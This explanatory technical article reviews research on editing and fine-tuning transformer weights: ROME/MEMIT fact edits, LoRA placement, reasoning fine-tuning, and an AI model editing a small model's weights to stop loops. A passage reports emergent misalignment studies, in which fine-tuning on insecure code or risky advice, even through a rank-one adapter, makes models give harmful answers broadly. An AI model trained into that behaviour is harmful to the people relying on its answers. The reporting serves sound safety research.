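The memory key appears at the country's name, so the edited matrix adds a vector that promotes "Boris". To answer in one pass, the model then has to look up Boris's spouse. But much of this kind of lookup happens in early and middle layers, many of which have already run. The prompt also doesn't contain Boris's name, so no position has the key that normally retrieves facts about him. The model may answer "Boris", because the edit promotes that name directly, or it may name Ana's husband, if training stored the president's spouse as a separate fact about the country.

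If the model first writes "The president is Boris", the name becomes part of the text, so the early layers can process it like any other name and retrieve "Clara" from weights that already held the fact.

Researchers call such consequences of an edit ripple effects. In 2023, Cohen and colleagues introduced a test for them, and Zhong and colleagues introduced MQuAKE, a set of questions that require linking several facts. Both groups found that edited models could often recall a new fact but did not apply it consistently.

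In October 2026, Ye and colleagues found much better results when they asked chat models multi-hop questions in the normal way and let them answer freely. A judge model scored how well the answers fitted the new fact, from 0 to 100.

| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 17.8 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.0 | 16.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

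When the same ROME-edited models had to complete a sentence directly, they ranked the edit's new answer above the correct one in 30–41% of multi-hop cases. In the example, the model would name Boris as his own spouse.

Ye and colleagues argue that an edit specifies only what the model should do on the edited prompt. Many sets of weights meet that requirement but produce different behaviour on other prompts, so a successful edit can't guarantee correct reasoning. They distinguish direct generalisation, where the edit itself has to change the answers to new questions, from compositional generalisation, where the model uses its existing abilities to combine the edited fact with others.

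The detailed results support the second idea. With ROME in Qwen3.5, 56.7% of answers got full marks and 24.2% got zero, so the model mostly used the new fact either fully or not at all. Among the correct answers, 81.3% gave the first fact before the second. The rest were written in other ways, such as giving the final answer directly, so writing out the steps isn't always necessary.

The step size used to search for the memory value also affects how an edit generalises. ROME and MEMIT usually take large steps, which produce unusually long vectors. Reducing the step size from 0.5 to 0.01 made MEMIT generalise better than a variant designed to stop the new answer from spreading.

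### Edits that ignore the rest of the sentence

The subject's memory key doesn't depend on the words that follow the subject, so it is the same in "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". An edit that makes the first sentence end in "English" therefore promotes "English" in both, and any adjustment for the "not" has to happen in later layers.

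Edits to the down matrix often don't hold up. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, made 2,000 CounterFact edits in Llama 3 8B Instruct. With MEMIT, the model gave the new answer to 98.2% of the normal prompts, but also to 69.4% of the negated ones, where that answer is wrong. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%.

They conclude that editing relies on shortcuts and that all nine methods fail on all four datasets. Their results don't fully support the second claim, because on one dataset MEMIT gave the new answer to only 6.2% of the negated prompts. The main comparison also lacks results for unedited models, which may handle negation badly too.

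After being edited with MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B produced the new answer in 93.4% of cases, but it judged the new fact true in only 37.3% on a true-or-false test. The edit promotes the word "English" but not the word "true", and the model may still retrieve the old fact in another way.

### When is a weight edit worth making?

The alternative is to put the new fact in the prompt, either directly or through a system that retrieves it when needed. Attention can read the fact from the text, where Boris's name is also available for the next lookup. The weights don't change, so damage from repeated corrections can't build up, and you can remove a correction by deleting a line.

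In early multi-hop studies, keeping new facts outside the weights worked better than editing the weights. Cohen and colleagues found that putting the new fact in the prompt beat the weight-editing methods they tested. Zhong and colleagues got much better results than weight editors by storing the new facts externally and having the model work through each question step by step. Neither study covers the newest editors or chat models, so the gap may now be smaller.

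Retrieval can miss the relevant fact, takes up space in the prompt, and leaves the old fact in the weights, where the model may still use it. A weight edit makes more sense if you distribute a model for others to run and can't control their prompts, or if the model has to work without a database. Researchers can also use weight edits to test what a matrix can do.

If you edit the weights, it is safer to keep the original model and a list of all corrections, and to apply the whole list to the original in one batch whenever the list changes. This avoids the drift from repeated updates, but it doesn't make each edit reliable. Yang and colleagues inserted 1,000 corrections into Llama 3 8B in a single MEMIT batch, and the model got fewer than 30% right when it answered freely.

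## Which matrices matter when fine-tuning changes behaviour?

No one type of matrix always matters most in fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In standard transformers, training the MLP matrices usually works better than training the attention matrices, even with the same number of trainable parameters. But training little besides the output matrices can give a model much of the benefit of reasoning training, and a rank-one change to a single down matrix can make a model give harmful answers on many subjects. These results show where a change is enough to alter behaviour, but the model may store the underlying ability elsewhere.

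### How LoRA changes a matrix

Most of the evidence comes from LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a matrix W and trains an addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) B A

If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n. The rank r is usually far smaller than m or n, and α is a constant. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. The addition, called an adapter, has r(m + n) trainable numbers, whereas W has mn. For Llama 3.1 8B and a rank of 16, that gives:

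| Matrix | Rows × columns | Full matrix | Adapter | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8M | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| W_down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7M | 294,912 | 0.50% |

At the same rank, the adapter for W_down has 2.25 times as many parameters as the one for W_Q, so comparing attention and MLP adapters at equal rank favours the MLP.

When the rank is one, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ, so the adapter adds α(a · x)b to the matrix's output. A ROME edit has the same form, but LoRA learns both directions from training examples.

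### Attention or MLP?

Edward Hu and colleagues, who introduced LoRA in 2021, recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and adapting just the query and value matrices became a common default. In *Where to insert LoRA adapters*, Raschka still suggests adapting those two when the number of trainable parameters must be kept small, and all the attention and MLP matrices otherwise.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) challenged the attention-only advice. The company fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with adapters on different matrices and searched for the best learning rate for each. Attention adapters of rank 256 did clearly worse than MLP adapters of rank 128, although they had about the same number of parameters (0.25 and 0.24 billion). Adding attention adapters to the MLP adapters did not improve results further. The pattern was the same in a mixture-of-experts model and in reinforcement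 learning on maths problems.

PEFT's *Method comparison*, a test for Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, had a similar result. It matched rank-32 adapters on the query and value matrices with rank-10 adapters on the three MLP matrices. The query and value adapters scored 48.2%, and the MLP adapters scored higher.

Adapting the original pair of matrices still compares well with adapting all four attention matrices. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) compared the two choices, halving the rank when adapting all four so that the adapters were equal in size. The pair was significantly better in two of eight comparisons and never significantly worse. One of those two gains was only about 2 points out of 100, so the choice matters little.

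MLP adapters also did better than attention adapters at storing documents. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression* (2026), attention-only adapters scored 0.02–0.09 lower than MLP-only ones on a 0-to-1 measure of overlap with the correct answer. With no document in the prompt, MLP-only adapters scored about the same as adapters on every matrix (0.207 and 0.208 on one dataset, 0.231 and 0.221 on another). This fits the evidence that MLPs store facts, but the attention adapters may have had fewer parameters, which could also explain their lower scores.

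The advantage of MLPs doesn't extend to every architecture. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) tested two hybrid models, which combine attention with other ways of moving information between positions. Attention-only adapters had the highest or nearly the highest average accuracy with the fewest parameters. When trained on maths problems, one model gained 9.4 percentage points per million parameters with attention-only adapters, compared with 0.7 with adapters in all layers. This ratio exaggerates the difference, because a small adapter can score well with a modest gain.

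### Why the changed matrix may not hold the ability

A change to one matrix can affect behaviour through other matrices that training did not change. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) describes models with adapters on only the query, key and value matrices. The researchers intervened separately on the output of each attention block and each MLP and measured how far the predictions shifted. Although the MLPs' weights were unchanged, they accounted for 58.4% of the total effect because they received the altered residual stream as input.

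It is hard to infer an ability's location from a change in weights. Suppose a head's value matrix W_V is the single number 2 and its output matrix W_O is the single number 3, so the head multiplies whatever it reads by 6. Doubling either number would make it multiply by 12. If you train both by plain gradient descent, W_V changes faster at first, because the head multiplies any change in W_V by 3 and any change in W_O by only 2. But this doesn't show that the original 6 was located in W_V, since it was the product of both numbers.

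Studies of fine-tuning therefore need different tests for different questions:

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Where did training put the change? | Compare the weights before and after |
| Where is a change sufficient? | Train or transplant one type of matrix and leave the rest alone |
| Where does the original ability lie? | Disable parts of a model that already has the ability |

### Does reasoning depend on the output matrix?

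*Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?* (Shao and Wu, 2025) argues that W_O is the most important matrix for reasoning, and perhaps the only one responsible for it. Shao and Wu compared Qwen 2.5 models with versions that DeepSeek had fine-tuned to write long chains of reasoning. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, the norm of the change in W_O was at least twice the norm of the change in any other matrix.

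The number of entries doesn't explain this, because the MLP matrices have more entries than W_O and still changed less. But *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the typical size of a weight differs between matrix types in ordinary models, so the same change can be large relative to one matrix's weights and small relative to another's. The norms also show only where training changed the weights.

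Shao and Wu next tested whether matrices from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model were sufficient by moving them into its base model without further training. The table shows how many of the 30 problems in a 2024 maths competition (AIME) each model solved.

| Matrices from the reasoning model | Problems solved | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2,421 |
| W_O | 6 | 5,418 |
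| W_Q, W_K and W_V | 0 | 2,058 |
| All MLP matrices | 0 | 15,532 |
| All | 7 | 11,892 |

Surprisingly, transplanting W_O helped, but the model solved only four more problems. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same swap made answers longer without a notable gain in accuracy. The failed swaps are only weak evidence that the other matrices don't matter, since matrices trained together may not work when separated.

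For larger models, Shao and Wu froze most of the weights and trained the rest on 1,000 worked solutions. They also trained the normalisation weights in every fine-tuned version. These are the results for Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct, in per cent.

| What they trained | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| Embedding and unembedding | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
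| The same, plus W_O | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
| The same, plus all attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| Everything | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

This is good evidence that training W_O, together with a few other parts, is enough for much of the improvement in maths. On the science questions, the same training gave only about a third of the gain from training everything. The experiment also did not test training the MLPs alone, or W_Q, W_K and W_V without W_O, so it can't show that W_O matters more than those matrices.

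Shao and Wu's last test set one type of matrix at a time to zero in layers 5 to 30. The model could still hold a sensible conversation without W_O, but it produced nonsense without W_Q or any of the MLP matrices. Shao and Wu conjecture that W_O handles reasoning and the other matrices handle conversation. However, zeroing W_O only removes the attention heads' output, while zeroing W_Q makes every head write an average over all earlier positions, which may do more harm than writing nothing. The test also measured conversation rather than reasoning, so it doesn't show that reasoning depends on W_O.

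### Evidence for the MLPs

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, ran nearly the opposite of the swap test. They took reasoning models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and replaced their MLPs with those of the base models, but kept the fine-tuned attention matrices, including W_O. The resulting models gave slightly longer and slightly more accurate answers than the base models, but showed little sign of reasoning.

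They then added small networks beside the restored MLPs and trained these networks to imitate the changes fine-tuning had made to the MLPs. The models gave long answers again, and the 32B version came close to the reasoning model's accuracy. So in these models, the fine-tuned attention matrices aren't sufficient without the changes to the MLPs. This is consistent with Shao and Wu's freezing test, because W_O was trained alongside the original MLPs in that test and could adapt to them.

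In the 7B model, only about 5,600 of the added networks' 229,000 features accounted for one typical habit, the use of hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features shortened answers by more than half and left accuracy unchanged on three of four benchmarks. On the fourth, AIME 2025, accuracy fell from 26% to 20%. The hesitation features relied mostly on information that the base model already computed, so fine-tuning seems to have added a trigger more than a new ability.

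Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, fine-tuned the same 32B model Shao and Wu used for their freezing test, again on 1,000 worked solutions. They put a rank-one adapter on each of the seven matrices in every layer, 64 layers in all. The adapters had less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model but achieved 73–90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 23.3% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for full fine-tuning.

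When Ward and colleagues removed all the attention adapters, the fine-tuned model got worse but still outperformed the base model. Removing all the MLP adapters hurt performance much more, and the model fell below the base model on one of three benchmarks. Individually, the gate adapters had the largest average effect on the output, possibly because even a rank-one change to W_gate can shift the gate inputs of every neuron in the layer.

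In the two experiments on this model, training W_O with the MLPs frozen could produce much of the improvement, but when every matrix was trained, the model relied mainly on the changes to its MLPs. Testing whether changes to a matrix are sufficient is therefore different from testing whether the fine-tuned model depends on them. Removing some adapters also somewhat exaggerates their importance, because the remaining adapters were trained to work with them.

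Neither experiment shows where a model's existing reasoning ability lies. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) investigates this by removing single heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B. Removing certain heads lowered accuracy on maths word problems by about 60 percentage points, while removing most others had little effect. Each head has slices of all four attention matrices, so the drop can't be attributed to W_O alone. The heads might also matter more for writing a usable answer than for reasoning.

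### How small a change can be enough

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced the effect with a rank-one adapter on a single down matrix. In Llama 3.1 8B, such an adapter would have 18,432 numbers, compared with eight billion in the whole model.

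The adapter can only add multiples of one vector b to the residual stream, scaled by how well the neurons' activations match one direction a. It can't store harmful advice on many subjects, so most of what the model needs to write that advice must already be in the other weights. The finding shows that changing one down matrix can be enough to cause misalignment, but it doesn't show that misalignment is stored there or that changing other matrices wouldn't work equally well.

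An adapter with few parameters doesn't necessarily make a small change. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the rank-one experiment on Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct with risky financial advice. Following the earlier work, they set α to 256, so the model multiplied BA by 256. In a second version, with rank-32 adapters on all the matrices they targeted, the multiplier was 2.

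Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, but the details depended heavily on the training data. Training on about 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice then had little effect. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Earlier work had linked sudden turns in the adapter's direction to the onset of misalignment, but in these experiments the turns didn't consistently match changes in behaviour.

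Rank-one adapters can also be enough for useful training. Thinking Machines found that rank-one adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on maths problems. The company attributes this to how little information this kind of training provides. If each attempt at a problem gives one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each give 320,000 bits. Rank-one adapters throughout Llama 3.1 8B contain about three million numbers, which is more than enough to store that information.

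### Why update norms can mislead

Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained a separate adapter on Qwen3-4B's four attention matrices for each of 50 fictional people, so that the model could recall facts about that person. Averaged over people and layers, the norm of the change was 0.668 for W_Q, 0.558 for W_O, 0.354 for W_V and 0.331 for W_K. Deng concludes that the adapters work more by altering queries than by adding new keys or values.

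But Qwen3-4B has 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so W_K and W_V have a quarter as many rows as W_Q. If every entry changed by the same typical amount, the norm of the change to W_Q would be twice that for W_K or W_V, which is almost exactly the ratio Deng found.

The way LoRA trains also predicts the output matrix's norm. In the standard setup that Thinking Machines describe, the rows of A start with about the same length regardless of matrix size. B starts at zero, and the Adam optimiser moves each entry by roughly the learning rate per step. If the entries of B end up about equally large, the norm of BA is proportional to the square root of the number of rows in the matrix. The table's predictions for the other matrices apply this rule to the measured query norm. The table includes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on which Deng repeated the experiment.

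| Matrix | Qwen rows | Predicted | Measured | Llama rows | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q | 4,096 | – | 0.668 | 4,096 | – | 0.654 |
| W_O | 2,560 | 0.528 | 0.558 | 4,096 | 0.654 | 0.657 |
| W_V | 1,024 | 0.334 | 0.354 | 1,024 | 0.327 | 0.341 |
| W_K | 1,024 | 0.334 | 0.331 | 1,024 | 0.327 | 0.328 |

The rule is rough, but its predictions are all within about 6% of the measured norms. The averages are therefore very weak evidence that training favoured the query matrix. Deng also interprets the larger output norm in Llama as a shift from W_Q towards W_O, but W_O has more rows in that model. Comparisons between layers don't have this problem, because each type of matrix has the same shape in every layer. In Qwen, the largest changes to the query matrices were in layers 21 to 35.

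Small samples can also mislead. A pilot with three people placed the output matrix of layer 30 among the three most changed matrices, but it ranked 31st with 50 people, and Deng withdrew the claim. The pilot also suggested that changes to the MLP were small, but adapters that cover only attention can't show how much an MLP would have changed.

Deng's intervention is better evidence that the query changes matter. Zeroing the query part of the adapters in layers 21 to 35 reduced correct recall of facts about a person from 42.0% to 22.3%. Accuracy on questions about things the person had never mentioned rose from 40.3% to 73.3%. Both results make sense if the model had lost part of its memory of the person and so answered "no" more often.

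Zeroing the query changes in layers 5 to 19 had almost no effect. Zeroing the value changes in layers 21 to 35 had more than half the effect of zeroing the query changes in the same layers, so the memory depends on both matrices. Deng did not report the same test for the output matrix.

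## Can behaviour be changed by editing chosen weights directly?

Editing a few chosen weights directly can change a model's behaviour, sometimes by a lot. In the best-known case, changing 0.016% of a small model's weights raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%, mainly because the model stopped repeating itself. There is little evidence that such edits can add an ability the model lacks, and a short training run often does about as well.

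The roles of the matrices suggest four main handles:

| What you edit | Expected effect | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's down column | Changes what the neuron writes | Applies to every text that activates the neuron |
| A neuron's gate row | Changes when the neuron acts | SiLU makes the size of the effect hard to predict |
| A head's block of W_O | Changes how strongly the head writes | Affects everything the head moves, and other heads may compensate |
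| A head's rows of W_Q or W_K | Changes where the head looks | Attention taken from one token goes to others, and several heads may share the edited keys |

Edits to the two writing matrices have the most predictable effects. Halving a head's block of W_O exactly halves what the head writes. Halving its rows of W_Q in a Llama-style model halves the attention scores, but not the attention itself. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 0, the first gets 98% of the attention, and after the scores are halved to 2 and 0 it still gets 88%.

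An older kind of edit replaces a whole matrix with a simpler one. In *The Truth Is in There* (2023), Sharma and colleagues replaced one matrix at a time with a low-rank version that kept only its strongest singular directions. GPT-J's accuracy on a set of factual questions rose from about 13% to 24%. The gains came mostly from reducing MLP matrices in late layers, while reducing attention matrices helped little. The discarded directions often promoted common words or wrong answers of the right type. Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix and the rank by trying many combinations, so they didn't need to know beforehand what the matrix did.

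### Redirecting one part by hand

The decomposition in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* allows a more specific edit. Replacing the write direction u of one rank-one part u vᵀ with another direction u′ changes the matrix's output by

(v · h)(u′ − u)

where h is the matrix's input. The part still responds to the same texts, but it writes something else.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports a direct weight edit meant to change the emoticons its four-layer model writes. The edit redirected one part of the down matrix in layer 2 to the token "o", as in the surprised face ":o". It worked, which supports the paper's account of what that part does.

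They also trained LoRA adapters to make the same change. An adapter trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on both of their measures. One trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects near the edit, but not on the other measure. The hand edit is therefore competitive mainly when examples are scarce, and it first required a compute-intensive decomposition of the whole model. The researchers call this edit cherry-picked, so it doesn't show how often a part can be redirected this cleanly.

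### How GPT-6 Astra edited a looping model

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, design the edit. They asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, better at maths without gradient descent. Astra could inspect and change Qwen's weights through Python, and could run Qwen on up to 50 batches of practice problems or other text.

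Astra's final edit changed the down columns of 64 neurons in layer 15 and 64 in layer 19. Each column has 1,024 entries, which makes 131,072 weights. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, gives the results:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
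| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The last row explains most of the others. When Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons at length before answering, it tends to repeat the same few lines until it reaches the limit of 32,768 tokens. It finishes only 7% of its answers, so it can't score well regardless of its maths ability.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reconstructs the search from the complete logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a passage of productive reasoning and a version of it that looped. Astra ran all eight through Qwen and recorded the residual stream at one layer. It then subtracted the average vector for the productive texts from the average for the looping ones and scaled the result to length one. This gave a direction u that the stream moves along when the model loops.

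Each down column w_j points partly along u, by an amount u · w_j. Astra's edit subtracts a multiple α of that part:

new w_j = w_j − α (u · w_j) u

Suppose u is (1, 0) and a column is (3, 4). With α = 1 the column becomes (0, 4), so the neuron no longer writes along u. With α = 6 it becomes (−15, 4), so the neuron now pushes the stream away from looping five times as strongly as it pushed towards it before.

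Astra tried several strengths on practice problems, using a new batch each time:

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

The random-direction control shows that disturbing these layers isn't enough. The final version edits only the 64 neurons per layer that wrote most strongly along u on looping text.

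### Why the edit works

All the changes within a layer are multiples of u, so the change to each down matrix has rank one. If v_j = −α (u · w_j) for the edited columns and 0 for the rest, then

Δ = u vᵀ,  change in the MLP's output = (v · h) u

Here h holds the neurons' activations. The edit always shifts the output along the same line, by an amount that depends on how active the chosen neurons are.

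Ideally, the push would be strong inside a loop and weak elsewhere. *Weight-Space Playground*, a demonstration by the software company TabbyML, suggests that it is. In its recorded runs, the push was about two to four times as large inside loops as in the rest of the same run. When TabbyML fed the looping text to the edited model, the model gave 15.9% of the loop's next tokens a probability below 90%, compared with 0.4% for the original model. The edited model therefore has many more chances to leave the loop. These numbers come from only four loops and one control, and show only a correlation.

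Other results also indicate that the edit removes an obstacle rather than adding mathematical ability, as Takehi and colleagues say. The score for following instructions tripled, although Astra was trying to improve maths. With the same tools, Astra could raise the MATH-500 score of Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops, only from 6.8% to 7.7%. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent test in which the unedited Qwen model scored 44–52% with its long reasoning switched off, the default. Changing one setting therefore seems to improve the score about as much as the edit did.

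### Did it take a language model to find the edit?

Takehi and colleagues predict that language models will soon optimise neural network weights by reasoning about them. Several respondents accept the result but dispute what it implies about Astra's understanding of weights.

Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, notes that Astra used no tools and worked only from the raw numbers on networks with 17,000 to 172,000 weights, but for Qwen it wrote programs and repeatedly ran the model. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, reports that Astra failed in all four attempts to tell from the weights alone which of two Gemma models was sycophantic. It did identify the copying heads in three small transformers without error, using the method Elhage and colleagues had published.

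Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, argues that a competent human researcher would have fixed Qwen in the same way. Goedecke mistakes the 32,000-token limit, where the test cuts the loops off, for the point where they begin. The recipe resembles activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the residual stream while the model runs. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that the edit is equivalent to steering along u with a strength that depends linearly on the current activations, which also follows from the formula above. They also point out that Astra's instructions mentioned looping as a possible problem but didn't say how to fix it.

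This is a strong reason not to treat the edit as a new kind of operation, but a weaker reason to call the result unimpressive, because Astra still had to choose the recipe, the layers and the texts. Wang and colleagues found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own output.

Barry shows that the slowest part of the search didn't need a language model. Finding u took Astra 15 minutes, while choosing the columns and their strengths took about 8 hours. Barry wrote that choice as a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

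minimise |v_1| + |v_2| + …

subject to v · h ≤ −δ on looping tokens, and |v · h| ≤ ε on productive tokens

The first condition requires the edit to push the model away from looping, and the second limits the disturbance elsewhere. ROME's formula involves a similar trade-off. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries tends to set most of them to zero, so the solution also determines which columns to edit. No v satisfies every condition on real data, so the program penalises violations instead of forbidding them.

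Barry kept eight columns per layer and compared the results on problems that had played no part in the fitting:

| Edit | Weights changed | GSM8K | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 22.9 |
| Astra's | 130,188 | 68.2 | 50.9 | 61.9 |
| Linear program, Astra's u | 16,291 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 59.7 |
| Linear program, u from Qwen's own output | 16,271 | 65.4 | 47.8 | 60.4 |

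Each solution takes about a minute on a GPU and changes an eighth as many weights. In the last row, a simple repetition detector labels Qwen's output, so no language model chose the direction. This version does worse on maths, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about Astra's texts, though the gap is small. Both linear programs still use Astra's choice of layers.

### A few minutes of training

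Takehi and colleagues did not use gradients, so their experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would have fixed the loops more easily. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) provides that comparison. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on the model's own correct answers to maths problems. Training took 2–9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights raised it to only 16.3%.

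The selected weights were mostly ones that multiply a single, nearly constant entry in each of the first three layers. If entry k of a matrix's input x is always close to some number c, then adding a vector d to column k changes the output by

x_k d ≈ c d

The edit adds almost the same vector to the residual stream for every token, so it acts like a bias term, which the model otherwise lacks. When Syed left the weights unchanged and added three fixed vectors to the stream instead, accuracy was the same as with an edit confined to those entries.

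Syed also tested both approaches under the original study's settings, counting only answers that were finished and correct. Astra's edit scored higher at the full limit of 32,768 tokens (52.1%, against about 45.7%), but the trained edits scored higher at every limit up to about 16,000 tokens, including 4,096 tokens (39.5%, against 6.7%). This may be because the trained edits' constant push makes the model finish sooner on every problem, including those that need long reasoning, whereas Astra's push grows when the model loops.

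Combining Astra's edit with the larger trained edit at half strength raised the score to 62.2% with half as many tokens. Astra's edit therefore has some useful effect that this training did not produce. But these results support Goedecke's view that training is usually the better way to change weights, at least with a few dozen good examples.

### What happens when you repeat the search?

Maier objects that Takehi and colleagues ran only one search for each budget. Allowing more runs of the model also didn't always improve the results. With a budget of 25, Astra's edit scored only 14.1% on MATH-500 and 39.9% on IFEval, below the 49.0% IFEval score with a budget of 10.

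Hu and colleagues later ran 16 searches with the same budget of 50, again using GPT-6 Astra as the editor. Three of them tried to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths. All three ended with an edit to the down matrix of layer 23, but the edits and their effects differed:

| Search | Values changed | Form of the edit | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 1,023 | One neuron's down column | 29.45 points |
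| First repeat | 1,037,572 | Rank-one change | 5.00 points |
| Second repeat | 1,981,083 | More than half the matrix | 27.30 points |

The smallest edit gave the largest gain, so the number of changed weights is a poor guide to the effect.

These edits are easier to interpret than most because layer 23 is the model's last. That layer's output passes only through the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix, so changing one down column directly affects only how one neuron raises or lowers token scores. That could be enough to make a repeated phrase less likely or the end of the reasoning more likely, but Hu and colleagues say that the mechanisms behind successful edits remain unclear.

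Edits to the first three layers, to layers 15 and 19, and to layer 23 can each greatly improve the same model's maths score. None of these improvements shows where the looping comes from. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer didn't predict how well an edit there would work.

Hu and colleagues also searched for edits on six other benchmarks and in a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives percentage scores on held-out questions before and after each edit. An asterisk means that Astra rejected the edit and kept the original weights.

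| Benchmark | 0.8B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8.4 → 37.8 | 97.7 → 97.4* |
| IFEval | 21.4 → 58.1 | 89.3 → 91.1 |
| SciBench (science problems) | 1.4 → 18.5 | 72.5 → 75.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 25.3 → 29.7 | 80.1 → 81.1* |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 0 → 0 | 1.5 → 3.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 34.2 → 35.1* | 82.9 → 82.2* |
| MedXpertQA (medicine) | 10.6 → 10.8* | 34.6 → 33.5* |

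Six of the 16 searches kept the original weights. In the 9B model, the gain on IFEval is about five more prompts out of 271, and the gain on SciCode would be equivalent to one more solved problem out of 65. The edits did little for the larger model, even on medicine and programming, where it had plenty of room to improve. It had less room on several other tests, especially maths.

Edits scored much better during a search than afterwards. The best edit for the 9B model's maths gained 29.7 points on practice problems but lost 0.35 points on MATH-500. For programming in the small model, a gain of 38.9 points during the search disappeared afterwards. The practice problems differed from the test problems, and the best of many noisy scores is usually too high. Astra was therefore often right to reject its own edits.

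The edits' effects on other benchmarks also suggest that the large gains came from a general repair. The maths edit raised the small model's SciBench score by 20.1 points, more than the 17.1 points from an edit designed for SciBench. The maths edit also added 12.2 points on IFEval.

### Benchmarks for agents that edit weights

A higher score can come from trial and error as well as from understanding. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) urges caution about reports of weight editing if the editor can't reliably tell from the weights what a network does. Researchers can test for understanding by planting a fault, so that they know what the editor should find.

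In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of 42 public networks, including 17 language models, to introduce two or three bugs in each, such as reordered neurons or reversed signs. The networks have 1 to 230 million parameters, and the bugs affect at most 3% of the weights. An agent has 25 minutes and 50 runs of the network to repair the damage, without using gradients or receiving any hint that the weights were changed. Its score is the share of the lost performance it restores. For example, if the bugs lowered accuracy from 71% to 12% and the agent raised it to 49%, it would score 37/59, or 63%.

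GPT-6.2 Astra restored 80% on average and solved 30 or 31 of the 42 problems. GPT-6.2 Sol came second with 49%, and GPT-6 Astra, the model that edited Qwen, restored 38%. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem.

Most agents found the bugs, but many then undid a correct edit because the score hadn't changed. The design makes this mistake easy to make, since reversing any one bug alone restores less than 20%. Gemini 4 Neon improved from 25% to 83% on nine of the problems when its time was extended to two hours. These results are good evidence that agents can diagnose damaged networks, but every planted bug has an exact fix, and a fault that arose during training may not.

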